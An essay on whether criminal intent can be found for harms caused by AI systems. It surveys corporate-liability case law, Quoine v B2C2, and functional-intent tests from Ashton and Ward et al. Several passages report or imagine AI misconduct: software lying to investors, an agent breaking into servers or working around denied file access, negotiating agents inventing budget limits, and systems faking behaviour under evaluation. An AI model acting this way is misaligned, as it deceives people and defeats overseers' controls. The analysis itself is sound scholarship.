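A company has no mind, but courts have convicted companies of crimes of intent for more than a century. They rely on attribution, which means treating the act or state of mind of one person as that of another person or of an organisation. Many lawyers would deal with AI in a similar way. People build a system, decide to release it and give it tasks, so these lawyers would look for intent in those people and the organisations they work for. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reports that most scholars in that field want responsibility to stay with the human behind the machine. Under this approach, purpose, knowledge and recklessness would keep their ordinary meanings, but it works only if somebody had the relevant state of mind about the harm.

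### How a company acquires a guilty mind

In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad, whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The trial court had fined the company $108,000, and the railroad argued that this punished innocent shareholders. The Court replied that a company can act only through its agents and profits from what they do, so judges may treat their knowledge and intent as the company's own. In the federal courts today, a company is generally guilty if any employee, however junior, commits the crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

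That rule requires at least one guilty employee. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several cheques for smaller sums. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their parts and that a company knows the total.

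Knowledge is easier to combine across people than intent. Two employees who each know half of an address know all of it between them, but combining innocent aims does not produce a guilty one. Later courts have mostly refused to find an intent to defraud by combining the states of mind of several innocent people.

English courts traditionally looked much higher up the company. In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price. An assistant had put out the wrong packets, and the store manager had not noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was another person's. The House of Lords held that the manager was "another person", because only those who act as the company's "directing mind and will", such as its directors, count as the company itself. This identification rule favours large businesses,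 because in a small one the person who breaks the law is often the person in charge.

The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, took a more flexible approach in Meridian (1995). An investment company's chief investment officer had used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand business without telling the board, and the company did not disclose the stake as the law required. Lord Hoffmann held that a court must ask whose knowledge should count as the company's under the particular statute. Here it was the officer's. Otherwise, he said, boards would have an incentive to give their investment managers as little attention as possible.

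The narrower rule continued to apply to most serious crimes. In 2018 the High Court refused to let prosecutors revive fraud charges against Barclays over its fundraising in the financial crisis. The accused executives included the chief executive, but the board had not given them complete authority over the deal.

Parliament has since moved closer to the American rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. In February 2025 the Government introduced a bill to extend this to all crimes. Since September 2025, a large organisation has also been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud.

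Each of these rules depends on a person's state of mind. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper, describes a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements are more persuasive and begins to make them. No employee checks the messages. In Britain, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to attract investment. The Law Commission thinks knowledge would be hard to prove, because nobody at the company knew of any particular statement. Recklessness might be hard to prove too, if the managers had not foreseen the risk or had reasonably thought it very unlikely.

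The table compares that case with one in which a junior employee notices the lies and dishonestly keeps the system running to win business. It assumes that the employee's conduct amounts to fraud and that the company is large.

| Rule | A junior employee commits fraud | Nobody knows or suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious guilt (US) | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Collective knowledge (US) | Adds nothing, because one employee already knows | The company may "know" if one employee saw the messages and another knew the facts, but that does not prove intent to defraud |
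| Identification rule (England) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Senior manager rule (UK, 2023 Act) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK, since 2025) | Guilty unless it had reasonable procedures | Not guilty |

Even the new offence of failing to prevent fraud requires a person to have committed the fraud. A company whose software deceives people without anyone's knowledge is not liable under it, however poor its fraud-prevention procedures were.

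### Intent in the way a business works

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's intent is embodied in its systems of conduct, its policies and its practices. Her theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", does not depend on finding a guilty individual. A system is a way of getting something done, so a company that sets one up and keeps using it shows what it is trying to do. A court applying the theory would examine how the system works, what it predictably produces and how the company responds to the results.

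Australia's highest court considered facts relevant to this view in Productivity Partners (2024). Captain Cook College sold vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Recruiters signed people up, and anyone still enrolled on a fixed date owed the money. The college used to phone new recruits to check that they wanted the course, and it withdrew those who had not started by that date. In September 2015, with its profits falling, it stopped doing both, although it knew these checks protected people from dishonest or careless recruiters. Enrolments rose sharply, and many people ended up in debt for courses they never took.

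The High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice Edelman discussed Bant's theory with approval. The decision to remove known safeguards showed what the college was doing, so no single sale had to show it. Judges reasoned similarly about the automatic cancellations in Coscia's trading program.

The decision gives the theory only limited support. The consumer law did not require proof that the college intended harm, and the college's senior managers understood the risk when they changed the process. The college was also seeking profit, and the students' debts were a side effect. That looks more like knowledge or recklessness than purpose. A theory that finds intent in systems has to distinguish between these, or it will treat badly run businesses as deliberate wrongdoers.

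Bant's approach would fit an AI company that switched off a safety filter because the filter was driving customers away. It fits less well when a model develops a harmful habit that nobody chose, because a company can hardly express its intent through a feature it does not know about. If the company discovers the habit and keeps selling the model, the habit starts to look like part of the company's way of doing business.

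### Thirteen mispriced trades

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to find a state of mind behind a computer program. Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The software calculated its prices from the best orders already on the exchange. Because it could not run without any orders, Boonen gave it a fallback "deep price", at which it would offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

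On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then stopped placing new orders for ether and bitcoin. The program had placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied. By 19 April the exchange had so few orders that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available to repay the loans. B2C2's software had meanwhile fallen back on the deep price, and in 13 trades it sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

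Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a buyer's mistake about a term makes the contract void if the seller actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the seller ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

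Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, looked to the programmer's state of mind. Boonen's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour could be traced to his choices. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the deep price, and had set out to exploit such a mistake. The majority gave most weight to what he knew when he wrote the program, but also counted anything he learned before the trades, because someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it is no better than someone who planned it.

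B2C2 won on this point. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his software working and to protect the company if something unexpected happened. Boonen had twice lowered the price, thought a sale at that price unlikely, and did not learn of Quoine's fault until afterwards. The majority would have rejected the common-law argument in any case, because the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract.

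Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He thought the majority's approach required "prophetic foresight", since Boonen would have had to predict these trades, or know that every possible trade at the price must be an error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought if he had known what was happening. Boonen in effect answered that question the next morning, when he saw the trades and emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, because nobody else had yet acquired rights in the money.

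The majority replied that the traders had chosen to deal through software and had not bargained for a chance to check each price before a trade went through. That is a reasonable ground for enforcing an unwelcome contract, but it is harder to see why B2C2 deserved a windfall that its own director recognised as a mistake as soon as he saw it.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority's test depends on more than determinism. A trained model can also give the same output for the same input if its random element is switched off, but no programmer chose that output. Boonen's program was easy to judge because he had written the rule and could explain it.

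Suppose B2C2's software had instead learned from simulated markets that asking for 10 bitcoin is profitable whenever other orders disappear. A court could ask Boonen why he had told the program to make money and which data he had trained it on, but he would have no reason to give for the price. The law firm Kingsley Napley said similarly that the trial decision would have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. The trial judge had expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

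The part of the majority's test that covers later knowledge would still work. If Boonen had seen in testing that his software profited from breakdowns in other people's systems, and had released it for that reason, he would be in much the same position as if he had written the rule himself. If he had never looked, the court would have no knowledge to attribute to B2C2.

Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, suggested in a 2018 patent case that courts would be able to identify the governing mind of a machine because they are used to doing so for corporations. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a corporation's governing mind always belongs to a person.

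Lord Mance's test works better for learned behaviour because it depends on how a person would have reacted to the result, not on who wrote the rule. It is suitable for deciding whether to reverse a trade, but it would be much more troubling as a basis for punishment. Courts would be convicting people for what they would have known, which is close to the test that Parliament abolished after Jim Smith's case.

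### From the system to a human defendant

Hallevy's 2010 article proposed three models of liability. One would convict the AI system itself, and the other two lead to a human defendant. In the simpler of those two, a person uses AI as a tool, as when a programmer designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. Hallevy treated the robot as an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal. Coco thinks the comparison is unnecessary because an AI system is simply an instrument, not a person used like one. A specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting system so that it bombs hospitals commits the crime as directly as if he had pulled a trigger. On either account, the person behind the system is liable.

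Hallevy's remaining model deals with systems that go beyond their instructions. If a programmer sends a robot to rob a bank and the robot kills someone, Hallevy would also hold the programmer responsible for the killing, provided it was a natural and probable consequence of the robbery. A programmer who planned no crime but should have foreseen one would be guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough.

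This second half is uncontroversial, but the first brings back an old problem. Under it, a person is convicted of an intentional crime because the result was probable, whether or not he intended it. The *Model Penal Code* does not accept that rule for accomplices. In Jogee (2016), the UK Supreme Court abolished a related rule, under which someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of a second if he had foreseen that his companion might commit it. Foresight is now only evidence that he intended to help with the second crime.

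A person can also be guilty of failing to stop what he has started. In Miller (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised what he had done, he had to take reasonable steps to deal with it. Coco sees similar scope to convict a user who realises that an AI system is acting unlawfully, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does not. An operator who watches an AI agent break into a stranger's server and lets it finish would be in roughly Miller's position, but an operator who first learns of the break-in from the logs a week later would not be, at least for that first break-in.

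The last possibility is that someone releases a system recklessly. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants but deploys it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school. He is reckless, but whether he is guilty of a war crime depends on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and has interpreted knowledge strictly. The general might escape conviction there because he thought the weapon would probably work this time.

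### What counts as a warning

To prove recklessness, a prosecutor will usually want to show that someone had warned the defendant. Just Security compares three American cases that suggest how specific the warning has to be.

In August 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana road. The car caught fire and three teenage girls died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, alleging that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous but put savings first. Indiana's law was newer than the car, so the trial concentrated on what Ford had failed to do in the 41 days before the crash, when it had already announced a recall. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Just Security infers that it is hard to convict a manufacturer, but jurors give no reasons, and they may have accepted another of Ford's arguments, such as that the collision would have wrecked any small car. Prosecutors had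 still established that they could bring such a case.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Days before the crash, an Uber manager had emailed executives to say that the test cars were having too many accidents. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

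People v. Knoller concerned a fatal dog attack. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and would be a liability in any household, and had advised her to muzzle and train them. There had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. She admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them through the building without muzzles. In 2001 the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway.

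A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, which in California does not require an intention to kill. The courts then disagreed about what she had to know. The trial judge thought murder required her to know that death was highly probable, and ordered a new trial. The Court of Appeal thought she only had to consciously disregard a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court chose a test between the two, that she had to be aware that she was endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less". The trial court later reinstated the murder conviction.

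Knoller had been warned about the danger posed by the particular dogs whose leads she was holding, and she did very little in response. Uber's executives had heard that their cars were hitting things, which is much less specific than hearing that the software could not handle a woman crossing the road. Someone at the company must have known about that limitation, but a prosecutor would have had to show who it was and that they understood it could kill.

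By that standard, a research paper reporting that language models sometimes deceive people is only a weak warning to any one developer. The developer has a strong warning if somebody with the power to withdraw its agent sees a log showing that the agent has twice broken into other companies' servers to get around an obstacle. The developer's response also matters. Ford could point to its recall, and a developer that added serious safeguards after the first break-in could point to those, even if they failed.

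### When nobody saw it coming

The main objection to this view is that sometimes, as in the striped-shirt case, no human intended or foresaw what the system did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers of learning machines may have too little control over them to deserve blame.

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that a neural network's decisions reveal little about what its creators intended if they can't explain or predict those decisions. People can answer questions in court, and their emails and memos help to show what they were thinking, but a neural network spreads its decisions across thousands of artificial neurons. A trader whose program manipulates a market may not have known that it would, and a public body whose program rejects people may be unable to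 say whether race played any part.

The gap is wider when several organisations are involved, which Coco calls the "problem of many hands". In the Law Commission's example, a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a company that built it on another developer's model, using data that a specialist firm helped to prepare. Each of the four may know something about a weakness in the system. The Bank of New England rule combines what the employees of one company know, but not what separate organisations know.

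Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where a person makes the decisions and AI only assists, the usual tests of intent should mostly still work. Where the system acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it. These factors are sensible to consider, but they measure care. A trader who fails to supervise his program may be negligent or reckless without intending to manipulate anything. If courts used the scale to find that he intended manipulation, they would be treating carelessness as intent, much as Lord Herschell refused to treat carelessness as fraud in Derry v Peek.

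One reply to the objection is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning, although it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and nobody can explain why. That need not matter in negligence, because it is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child somehow. The Law Commission says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers might still escape liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution.

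The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar position in July 2026. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concluded that a developer or deployer would probably be liable for harm that a system caused autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a court should look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, not in the output itself. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the Taskforce expressing confidence in English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system".

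That confidence is reasonable for negligence claims, but not for wrongs that require intent. The Taskforce itself thought that a developer or user would be liable in deceit for a chatbot's false statement only if they had intended the chatbot to make it and someone to believe it. A general awareness that AI systems do unexpected things falls well short of that intent. It might support a charge of recklessness, but only if releasing the system was an unjustified risk, and a company that had tested its product thoroughly could argue that the risk was justified.

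The other reply is to accept the gap, as defenders of the guilty-mind requirement do. The Law Commission's concern is whether a particular gap defeats the purpose of the law that leaves it open. The baby's injury may well be an accident that calls for compensation but not prosecution. The lies to investors are harder to accept, because the company makes money from them and can keep its employees ignorant by not checking the messages. A duty to check would deal with this problem more directly than a wider definition of intent.

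The discussion paper made no proposals. It ended by raising the "potentially radical" option of giving some AI systems legal personality, but expressed doubt that current systems were advanced enough. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025) followed in September with ten projects, including automated decisions by public bodies and product liability. The consultation on product liability opened in October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists a proposal to count AI systems as products, so that people they injure could claim compensation without proving fault, and gives late 2027 as the expected date of the final report. The proposal could help the baby's family, but it would not make the company that misled its investors guilty of a crime.

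## The view that an AI system can have intent of its own

When a company's software learns to lie to investors and no employee knows, there is no human intent to attribute to the company. Some computer scientists and lawyers would look for intent in the software itself. They hold that an agent intends a result if it chooses an action because it brings about the result, and would choose differently if the result no longer depended on that action. An observer can check for this pattern, called functional intent, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Most defenders of this view do not claim that a machine with functional intent is morally guilty of anything.

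Ashton argues that intent does not require a human brain. New Caledonian crows make hooks from sticks to pull grubs out of trees, and in captivity they have made them from wire. Octopuses use tools. A swarm of bees sends out scouts to compare nest sites, then settles on one through something like a vote. Ashton also cites the conviction of companies for crimes of intent, but concedes that a sceptic could attribute that intent to the people inside them. The animals are better evidence that purpose can exist without a human mind, though they don't show that it should matter in law. Gervais and Nay point out that lawmakers have always known that animals pursue goals, and have responded by making owners liable.

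Intent is easy to find in some older AI programs because their programmers wrote out beliefs, desires and intentions as separate items. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work on autonomous systems, contrasts these programs with agents that learn from data, which contain no explicit intentions. According to the same work, it is still reasonable to hold a manufacturer to a higher standard if its agent causes harm intentionally than if the harm is accidental. Drawing that distinction requires a definition of intent that works for learned behaviour.

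### Definitions from case law

Ashton took definitions from the courts, expecting them to protect programmers better than definitions from psychology or ethics would. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have done something else.
2. It was able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aimed at the result, or, by its own estimate, some other available action was less likely to cause it.

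The third condition does not require the result to be likely, so it covers the assassin who fires from too far away. It also depends on what the agent believes, so someone who plants a dummy bomb, thinking it is real, intends an explosion even though none can happen. Ashton adds that an agent directly intends any step it must bring about to achieve its aim, as the man who bribed the mayor intended the bribe.

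An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent judges that the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or almost certain to follow if the agent achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomber with unreliable equipment, who thinks the bomb may fail but that the side effect is almost certain if it works.

The weak point is the second half of the fourth condition. Ashton included it because courts infer aims this way. If someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head when they could have put it down, a court doesn't need a confession to infer that they meant to kill. But read literally, the condition implies that a self-driving car directly intends every foreseeable crash, because it could have made a crash less likely by staying in the garage. The bomber would also directly intend the passengers' deaths, since he could have left the bomb at home, and the separate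 definition of oblique intent would be redundant. Ashton warns that the condition needs care, and mentions a car so safe that it never goes out. It would be better to treat the availability of a safer action as evidence of an aim than as a substitute for one.

Not every program can have intent under these definitions. A system early in its learning may act at random to find out what happens, and Ashton doubts that it intends the results. Other systems learn which actions lead to rewards without explicitly predicting their effects, which makes the third condition hard to apply.

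An agent might also avoid meeting the first condition by leaving itself only one option later. Ashton therefore defines ulterior intent, which an agent has if it is already committed to acting intentionally should some situation arise. This commitment is easier to prove in software that has stopped learning than in a person, because the software's responses are fixed. Ashton acknowledges the awkward result that a system that would respond criminally to some rare situation might count as attempting the crime from the day of its release.

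### What if the result were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intent based on the agent's reasons. An agent intended to cause an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did, another action would have been just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so by this test she intended to make them grow.

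They apply the test to a system that recommends videos. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Users watch whatever matches their taste, and they also watch addictive content whether or not it matches. Suppose the system shows everyone addictive content, and compare this with always showing comedy:

| What the system shows | Score from comedy-lovers | Score from drama-lovers | Average score |
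|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, if drama-lovers were certain to watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the guarantee, always showing comedy is worse than showing addictive content by 0.5. With it, the two are equally good, and the system has no reason to prefer addictive content. The system therefore showed addictive content in order to make drama-lovers watch. The same comparison with always showing drama proves that it also intended comedy-lovers to watch.

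The test shows that the system in the example aims to keep people watching, but not that it meant to get anyone hooked. The system can infer each user's taste from past behaviour, and showing people what they like scores 1, the same as showing them addictive content. The score therefore gives it no reason to choose addictive content over content that users would enjoy. To prove that the system meant to get users hooked, a regulator would have to include the user's habit in the model and show that the system's score depended on it.

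The guarantee has to cover the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax bill, and would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it, because guaranteeing it would not affect her choice.

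The test also excludes lucky outcomes. Some users may fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system a score of 1 whatever it has shown them. The system does not intend this, because it cannot influence who falls asleep. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a similar definition in 2018, but it counted an outcome as intended only if it was the best one possible. Ward and colleagues show that if a sleeping user is worth more to the system than a waking one, the 2018 definition gets the answer backwards, because it implies that the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

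Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision, through the outcome, to its score. Designers can therefore prevent some kinds of intent by making sure the score does not depend on the outcome.

### The car beside the garage

Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so under the test he did not intend to destroy the car.

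Ward and colleagues accept this result because they set out to capture only direct intent. The law is often stricter with someone like Bob. Under the *Model Penal Code* he destroyed the car knowingly, and many offences require no more than knowledge.

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) finds the same omission in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The example is an aircraft owner who can either bomb his own plane or go shopping. He values the insurance money at 100 and the shopping trip at 1. Suppose he also values the passengers' deaths at minus 20, so that planting the bomb is worth 80 to him. If he were certain to get the money either way, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it, so the money is his reason for planting the bomb. If only the deaths were certain either way, shopping would be worth minus 19 and he would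 still plant the bomb. The deaths are therefore not his reason, and under the definition, he does not intend them.

Ashton would also count a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a high threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves its aim. The passengers' deaths meet this test even if the bomb is unreliable, because the owner collects the money only if it explodes.

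A court could apply this rule without knowing what the system valued. The rule counts even trivial side effects as intended, such as the owner missing his shopping trip, but a court would consider only results that the law forbids. A rule like this seems essential for AI. Ashton expects AI systems to do what would be criminal for a human more often as a side effect than as an aim, and a test of aims alone would miss most of those cases.

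### Testing a system from the outside

Nobody can read a list of values out of most AI systems, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of their test that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently.

They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which a player avoids obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of each level. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always there. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get them. The first agent had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, but this didn't show in training because reaching the end of the level also meant getting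 the coin.

The team then gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When the team told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

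Another of their examples went wrong. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. They then repeated the request but added that the user already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user to make a bomb.

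Ward and colleagues give two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case GPT-4 did not intend to teach anyone to make the explosive. They compare this to a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, but the explicit mention of C-4 made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

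On either explanation, the experiment did not meet the test's requirement to fix one outcome and leave everything else unchanged. With a language model, experimenters usually "guarantee" an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, and the model may respond to any word in that sentence. As a control, the experimenter could name C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the change.

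The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is certain to stay warm anyway, so by this test the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system's behaviour resembles rational pursuit of a goal. Functional intent is therefore a matter of degree, whereas a jury has to decide whether a defendant had the required intent.

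### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

In two experiments reported in 2026, Gervais and Nay looked for the signs of purpose that courts look for in people. In the first, they told an AI agent to build a web service that checks the identity of its users, then sabotaged the work. Software components were missing, the system blocked access to files, another program occupied the connection the service needed, and settings became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the faults at random.

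The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never repeated a command that had failed, but tried other approaches, often referring to what had gone wrong before. Surprisingly, it finished most often when all four kinds of fault were present. Gervais and Nay think small repairs were hopeless in those trials, so the agent had to start again with a new design or even a new programming language. In several of the trials where it gave up, it had still written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run.

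In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue, protect the company's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. They reached agreement every time, usually in less than half of the permitted rounds, and came up with terms that were not in their instructions. They also misled each other by inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

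Gervais and Nay conclude that AI agents can show the structured purpose that the law associates with intentional conduct. They do not claim to have found consciousness or moral agency, and they note that the tests took place in controlled settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

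The first experiment is good evidence that the agent was trying to build the web service, which was its assigned task and not wrongful. Morissette's persistence in collecting the bomb casings likewise proved that he wanted them, but not that he knew they belonged to someone. For most serious wrongs, a court needs to know what the actor intended or understood about the harm, and an agent can pursue a task persistently without representing harm at all.

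Persistence is more incriminating when the obstacle is another person's refusal. Each time C.W. blocked Counterman, he could tell that C.W. did not want to hear from him. The faults in the experiment were mostly breakages, but file permissions were an exception. In a test, denied access is one more fault to work around, but on a real company's computer it may mean that somebody decided to keep the agent out. An experiment on wrongful intent would have to make that difference clear to the agent and see whether it stopped.

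The negotiations come closer to a legal wrong, because an invented budget limit is a false statement that could cost the other side money. But *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper that urges caution about claims of AI "scheming", says that deception also requires the agent to privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. The buyer's agent may have known that it had no budget limit, or it may have just produced the sort of thing that buyers say. Ward's test could help distinguish these possibilities. If the buyer's agent still claimed a limit after the seller had agreed to the lowest price, the claim was probably a habit of speech and not a means of getting a better deal. If the agent dropped the claim, researchers would still need evidence that it represented the claim as false.

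### Putting a number on it

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average score places the system in one of five levels. In their hypothetical example, an assistant drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without instructions, and suggests negotiating positions. They give it about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest level, and recommend that the lawyer approve its important clauses.

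Chiappetta and Mahari mainly argue that developers decide how much functional intent a system has. Giving a system less memory shortens its commitments, and limiting how far ahead it plans reduces its foresight. They conclude that developers should not build systems at the highest levels by default. They also say that nobody has yet validated the scale, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system could fake intentional behaviour during an evaluation.

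Averaging the dimensions does not suit law well. A system with zero for foresight and full marks on every other dimension would score 3.2 and rank above the contract assistant, although a court could hardly say that it knew what it was doing. The score also measures a capacity, so it might help an insurer or a regulator decide how closely to watch a system before anything goes wrong, but it cannot show that the system intended a particular harm.

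### Three uses in law

Gervais and Nay want courts to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes and not for others. They suggest five factors:

- how much the system initiates and decides without human direction
- how persistently it pursues a goal around obstacles
- whether its design leads people to trust it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, as in finance or healthcare, or with children.

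Proponents of this view would count an AI system's conduct against the people who built or used it, rather than make the system a defendant, because someone who gives an agent a broad mandate takes the risk of how the agent carries it out. American law already holds an employer liable for a lie that an employee tells within the scope of the job. If software has replaced the employee, a court must first decide whether the software's false statement counts as a lie, and a definition of functional intent would give the court a standard to apply.

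Only the first two factors are closely related to intent as Ward or Ashton defines it. A chatbot does not become more purposeful because its users are children or because its makers cannot explain it. Those facts are good reasons to demand more care from the makers, or to draw conclusions against a company that controls a system and cannot account for it. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors justify attribution and do not prove intent in any deeper sense. But a court that relied on the last three could call a system's conduct intentional without finding that the system had aimed at anything.

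Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the system's behaviour as evidence about people. They describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. Without further instructions, the system creates a team of smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A court cannot hold the software liable, and the user only asked for a report. Mukherjee and Chang would examine three features of the system:

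- Its goals are evidence of its makers' intent. If developers rewarded it for getting around copyright protection, that is direct evidence that they intended infringement. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" suggests recklessness or negligence.
- Its predictions are evidence of what its makers could have foreseen. If its logs rated copying from protected sites as the most efficient method, the developer could not credibly call the copying unforeseeable.
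- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care the makers took.

This approach avoids most of the philosophical difficulty, because the intent that ultimately matters is a person's. It also helps with a problem Ashton identifies, which is that a person who knowingly helps another commit a crime is an accomplice, but an owner cannot be an accomplice to software because software cannot legally commit a crime. If a court could establish the software's aim, the owner would find it harder to deny having known it.

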